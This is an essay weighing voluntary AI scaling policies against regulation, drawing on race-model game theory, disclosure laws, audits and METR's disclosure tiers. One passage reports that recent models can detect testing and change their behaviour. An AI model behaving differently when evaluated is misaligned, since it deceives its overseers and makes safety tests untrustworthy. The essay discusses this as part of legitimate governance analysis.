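The people who designed scaling policies mostly think the policies can't replace regulation. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano (2023) predicted that some companies would never adopt such policies and that oversight of the others would be inadequate. He also thought the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to choose. METR described the policies as a first step that concerned companies could take on their own.

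Christiano supported the policies partly because he expected them to make good regulation more likely, by showing lawmakers what companies already did and giving everyone practice with the procedures. He would have had "significant reservations" if he had expected the opposite. Transformer reports a similar view, that careful regulation is impossible if even many experts don't know what companies are building.

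This prediction has come partly true. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), company policies have informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York, and Anthropic counts those rules among the successes of its first policy. But all three sets of rules mostly require companies to write and follow their own frameworks. Christiano therefore seems right about disclosure laws, but it is too early to tell whether he is right about laws that set a minimum level of safety.

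In its current policy, Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties". These third parties would decide which companies had to make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case was good enough.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* a law requiring a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He compared this to how the United States regulates aircraft. Ayobami also wants compulsory audits and suggests licences before deployment.

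President Trump takes the opposite position, that AI companies should police themselves, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objected even to the government's informal reviews of new models. Opponents of new regulation only have to show that rules would make things worse, not that company policies work perfectly. But to show that these policies can replace regulation in all three senses, they need four premises.

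### Premise 1: developers know most about the risks

Companies are generally better placed than regulators to test their models and judge their safeguards, especially before a model's release. Ayobami, who wants regulation, agrees that companies have this advantage. Officials would probably write worse biological tests than companies do.

People who agree on how large a risk is can still disagree about whether it is acceptable. A company that would earn billions from a model might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of the model contributing to a disaster, while people who would earn nothing from it might not. Christiano thought a very good scaling policy could cut the risk from AI about tenfold, but that people could reasonably deny that a private company was "responsible" if it caused a 1% risk of extinction.

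Outsiders may need to understand the developer's tests to choose a sensible level of risk, which is a good reason to require the developer by law to explain them.

Developers may also know less about their models than the premise suggests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and argues that full access to the weights and training records doesn't solve this. A regulator would have the same problem, which is a reason not to rely on any test results, whether a company publishes them voluntarily or under a legal duty.

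### Premise 2: tests and thresholds change faster than statutes

Anthropic has published nine versions of its scaling policy in under three years, and several of the changes fixed mistakes. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act and that AI can change completely in that time.

A company can loosen its own policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Changes to Anthropic's first policy required board approval, which Christiano called much better than nothing, but he wanted effective independent oversight.

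A legislature also doesn't have to put the tests in the statute. Ayobami gives the example of bank stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a recession. Before the 2008 crisis, American banks designed their own hypothetical recessions. After Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied standard scenarios, and banks could still use their own models to estimate how they would fare. The Federal Reserve could change the scenarios without a new law.

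The slowness of legislation is a reason to keep detailed thresholds out of statutes, but it doesn't show that companies should set them. Agencies could set them instead, although they can be slow too.

### Premise 3: reputation, staff, customers and investors supply enough pressure

Some evidence supports this premise. Anthropic's first policy led the company to build filters against weapons requests, and some other companies later introduced similar filters.

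But Anthropic says that it could introduce these safeguards alone at reasonable cost, and that this may not be true of the stronger ones it would need later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes the work of Jonas Schuett, who argues that the high cost of pausing gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially. He wants developers to have internal auditors who check whether they keep their commitments.

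Investors have some reason to insist on safety, since a disaster could ruin the company responsible, but they can lose only what they invested. If a company worth $500 billion contributed to a disaster that cost $5 trillion, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of the damage. In every year without a disaster, they would also receive the profits from moving faster.

### Premise 4: every developer that matters takes part

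Only a few companies can build the most capable models, so a voluntary system doesn't need thousands of members. The twelve companies on METR's list of published policies include the best-known American developers but none from mainland China. Companies that think safeguards are a waste of money are also the least likely to volunteer.

Laws don't cover every developer either. California doesn't require a safety policy from a developer with revenue below $500 million, however powerful its models. American law is hard to enforce against a Chinese laboratory that does no business in the United States. Christiano warned that if only Western countries paused large training runs, some AI development might move to places with laxer rules. For a similar reason, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules.

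Voluntary schemes and laws leave different gaps. A small start-up or a foreign laboratory can join a voluntary scheme even if no law requires it to. A large company that sells its models in California or the EU can stay out of a voluntary scheme but must still obey the law there. The law therefore covers the most important case if the main worry is a reckless company with a lot of money.

### A race between two companies

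The third premise matters most for how companies behave, and a simple model shows how much pressure it requires. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two companies racing for a large prize. Each can keep its safeguards or drop them. Safeguards cost money and slow a company down, but a winner that has dropped them risks a disaster in which it loses everything.

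In the researchers' main example, the prize is worth 10,000, and a careful company takes 100 steps to reach it. Safeguards cost 1 per step, and a company without them moves 1.5 times as fast. At each step, the companies also share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed. If the chance of a disaster is 50%, each company's average payoff per step is:

| | The other keeps its safeguards | The other drops them |
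|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its safeguards | 51 | 0.6 |
| Company drops them | 76.2 | 38.5 |

If both companies keep their safeguards, each gets half the prize, worth 50 per step, plus 2 from the market, minus 1 for the safeguards, for a total of 51. If only one drops its safeguards, it wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which is worth 150 per step, and earns 2.4 from the market, for a total of 152.4. A 50% chance of losing everything reduces its expected payoff to 76.2.

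Each company gets 51 if both keep their safeguards and 38.5 if both drop them, so both want an industry in which everyone is careful. But each does better by dropping its own safeguards, whatever the other does. If both follow that reasoning, each ends up with 38.5. A pledge to be careful doesn't change these payoffs unless a company loses something by breaking it.

Companies could easily overlook the benefits of safeguards. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models play a version of this race, uses the same market payoffs for each step but counts the prize and the risk separately. On the market payoffs alone, each company earns 1 if both are careful and 2 if neither is. The whole benefit of the safeguards comes from avoiding a disaster, so it wouldn't appear in a company's quarterly results.

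Suppose a regulator fines any company that drops its safeguards. A company earns 76.2 per step if it drops them alone and 51 if both companies keep them, so a fine above 25.2 per step makes dropping them alone unprofitable. But if the fine is below 37.9, a company that expects its rival to drop its safeguards will still drop its own, because keeping them alone earns only 0.6. Above 37.9, each company does best to keep its safeguards whatever it expects the other to do. If the regulator catches only half of the violations, both fines would have to be twice as large.

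Even the smaller fine is about half of what a careful company earns in the race. The EU's AI Act generally limits fines on developers of general-purpose models to 3% of annual turnover, and California's SB 53 limits them to $1 million per violation. Fines of that size might get a company to publish an overdue report, but they probably wouldn't stop one that expected to win an enormous prize by cutting corners.

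Blocking a release is a stronger deterrent because the company loses the prize. If a blocked company gets nothing, about a one in three chance of a block is enough to make it unprofitable for one company to drop the safeguards alone. This is a good argument for including the power to block releases in Amodei's proposal, though it assumes that officials can tell which companies have been careless.

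A law might instead require each company to disclose whether it has kept its safeguards, with no penalty for dropping them. This wouldn't change the payoffs, so a company that learns its rival has dropped its safeguards will probably drop its own.

Disclosure can still help if it is fast. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over 100 steps, both companies start careful, and each will permanently drop its safeguards once it learns that the other has. A company that drops them first gains an extra 25.2 per step until its rival finds out, then earns 12.5 less per step than if both had stayed careful. It comes out ahead only if it can hide this for at least 34 steps.

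This deterrent weakens towards the end of the race. If news takes ten steps to reach the rival, dropping safeguards benefits a company once there are 30 steps left, because the rival has too little time to retaliate. A company that expects this has a reason to drop its own safeguards earlier. Customers and recruits could also punish a careless company once they found out, but their reaction would have to cost it as much as the fine.

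### When disclosure makes a race worse

Information about capabilities may have a different effect from information about safeguards. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has some level of ability and can increase its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. The fewer precautions the winner takes, the more likely a disaster is.

In a hypothetical race, two teams would each be as unhappy about the other's success as about a disaster, and the largest possible gap in ability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution. If neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, both take full precautions and there is no risk. If each knows only its own ability, the chance of a disaster is 33%. If each knows both teams' abilities, it rises to 42%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

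Emery-Xu, Park and Trager question the model's assumptions that the more capable team always wins and that only the winner's behaviour creates risk. Luck also matters in a real race, so a company gains less by cutting corners. They find that revealing capabilities is safer than keeping them private unless the race is highly "decisive", meaning that a small lead in capability nearly guarantees victory. They also warn against trusting any one model too much, including their own.

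Their result is reassuring for an ordinary technology, but automated research could make the AI race more decisive. If a company that is three months ahead can use its models to get six months ahead, its rivals have more reason to panic when they learn about the lead. Laws about capability thresholds should therefore require companies to disclose their safeguards as well. A company that learns its rival has a very powerful model may hurry, but it has less reason to drop its own filters if it also learns that the rival has kept its filters.

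### The case against mandates

Even if voluntary policies fail to secure good conduct, regulation might be worse, for example if lawmakers set detailed rules too early. Amodei argues that this was a serious risk in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law could have created pointless work while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, hoping the resulting evidence would help lawmakers write better rules later.

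Ayobami's proposal shows how quickly a detailed rule can become outdated. In April 2025, he suggested four levels of risk, each with a list of tasks. A model would reach the third level if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and its developer would then need strong safeguards before release. He took that threshold from Anthropic's own policy. Less than a year later, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached the threshold, and the company has since dropped it.

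Ayobami meant his list only as an illustration. A supporter of regulation could also use the example to argue that this was exactly when the law should have taken effect. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has abandoned a threshold because it was badly designed or because it was becoming inconvenient.

Han and colleagues give a more theoretical reason for caution. In their model of a race, if the chance of a disaster is 20% instead of 50%, each company gets 61.6 per step when both drop their safeguards and 51 when both keep them. A penalty would then make both companies worse off. But these payoffs don't include harm to anyone else, and most people would find a one in five chance of a disaster unacceptable. The model supports only the weaker point that compulsory safeguards are wasteful when they prevent little harm.

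Mandates can also encourage box-ticking. Anthropic extended its three-month testing deadline to six months after finding that the shorter deadline made teams prioritise frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. If a statute had set the three-month deadline, Anthropic might have had to keep running the poorer tests until the legislature changed the law.

Many rules would cost small firms a larger share of their revenue. A $5 million audit would take 10% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $50 million, but 0.025% at one that brings in $20 billion. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Amodei's proposal would provoke accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Exempting smaller companies answers most of this objection, but the rules would then not cover a small company that builds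 a dangerous model.

A regulator may also be too weak or too slow. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and rates the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as strong on accountability. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, and it can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. A competent regulator is therefore possible, but most of these devices do one narrow task, and none used generative AI. Amodei, who wants aviation-style rules for AI models, complains in the same essay that new drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the FDA or its European equivalent. A regulator that took even one year to review an AI model might approve it after its developer had built a better one.

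Finally, companies may avoid looking for dangers they would have to report. Suppose a company thinks a thorough test has a 30% chance of putting its model over a threshold, and that the resulting launch delay would cost $500 million. The test then has an expected cost of $150 million, plus the cost of any laboratory work. A law can reduce this incentive by requiring the test and having someone else run it, as Amodei proposes.

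Under voluntary policies, too, a company can suffer for its own honest findings, as Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic illustrates. The objection therefore applies to any system with this effect, whether voluntary or legal.

### Holding companies to their own policies

California, New York and the EU have taken a middle position by legally requiring the largest developers to publish a policy and follow it. Han and colleagues' model gives this approach some support. In the model, two companies can agree before a race begins that they will keep their safeguards. Only a company that agrees and then breaks its promise faces a penalty, either from its rival or from an outside institution. A company may refuse to agree, but its careful rival will then drop its own safeguards too.

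In the example with a 50% chance of disaster, the companies get 38.5 each if they refuse and 51 each if they agree, so both have a reason to agree if the penalty for cheating is large enough. If a disaster is unlikely, they can decline, so they aren't forced to adopt useless safeguards. Han and colleagues found that this arrangement worked better than punishment alone when companies would otherwise drop safeguards that both would benefit from keeping.

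In the model, everyone knows what a company means when it promises to keep its safeguards, but a real company can write a promise so vague that it is almost impossible to break.

Suppose company A promises that its filters will stop at least 99% of weapons requests before it releases a model, and company B promises "appropriate" filters. A releases a model whose filters stop 97%, and B releases one whose filters stop 60%. A has broken the law and B probably hasn't, although B's model is far easier to misuse, so A's lawyers will probably recommend vaguer wording next time.

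The incentive is real, but there is little evidence so far that companies have responded to it. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than eight weeks after California's law took effect, which looks suspicious, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since before the state passed the law. Anthropic also keeps some legal duties in separate documents, but says it does this to focus its policy on the most important measures.

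There are three main remedies, and each would affect company B differently.

The law could set minimum content for company policies, such as requiring B to state what share of weapons requests its filters stop. B could report 60% and still release the model legally, but customers and journalists would see the number. Ayobami would go further by replacing phrases such as "significant uplift", which Meta used in its 2025 policy, with lists of tasks. If a model could do one of the tasks, or something equally dangerous, the developer would have to take a fixed action.

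Under approved standards, a regulator could require every company's filters to stop at least 95%. B would have to improve its filters or withhold the model, and A's stricter promise would put it at less of a disadvantage. This remedy changes companies' behavior the most, but it is also the most exposed to the objections about early rules and weak regulators, since someone has to choose the number and keep it up to date.

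**Independent audit.** Neither remedy helps much if B reaches 95% by testing its filters on easy requests, but an auditor could test them on harder ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that company frameworks have no standardised external audits and that outside assessments of compliance with them remain limited.

An auditor also has to be independent in practice. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they work beside Anthropic staff who earn five times as much for similar work, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. If the industry's investors pay them equally well, they may end up like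 Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

Karpf accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself, which is a little unfair, because Amodei asks governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies and wants officials to be able to block a release. But Karpf's question about pay is a good one, and making audits compulsory doesn't resolve it. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, the developer would still choose and pay its reviewer. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself.

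### METR's tiers of disclosure

METR's proposals on loss of control of AI systems combine voluntary disclosure with preparation for legal duties. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan with several tiers. Companies give METR information it requests, and METR combines this with its own tests and evidence of what AI has done in the real world to assess the overall risk from each company. It then uses those assessments to publish a regular judgment about the whole industry.

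This can be useful even if the public doesn't see every secret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the first trial of the approach, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can't check the redacted material, but they learn whether it would have mattered. For Anthropic's research acceleration, however, METR acknowledged that most of its best evidence was missing.

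An industry-wide assessment could make companies more willing to cooperate, since it doesn't have to single out any of them, but it could also hide which company poses the most risk. If three companies each had a 0.1% chance of losing control of their models in a year and a fourth had a 2% chance, the industry's total risk would be about 2.3%. Someone who saw only the total wouldn't know that fixing one company's problems would remove most of the risk.

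METR also wants the government to prepare further tiers of mandatory requirements. Its *AI action plan comment* asked US officials to consider three kinds, "as future circumstances may warrant". Developers would have to report training runs and deployments above some scale. Above some scale, they would also need outside oversight of their plans for public safety and national security. Developers of more capable models would need stronger security and internal controls.

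The voluntary tiers can start immediately and go into more detail than a new law probably would, but they work only for companies that cooperate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's trial, but xAI did not. A legal duty to report large training runs would apply to all five.
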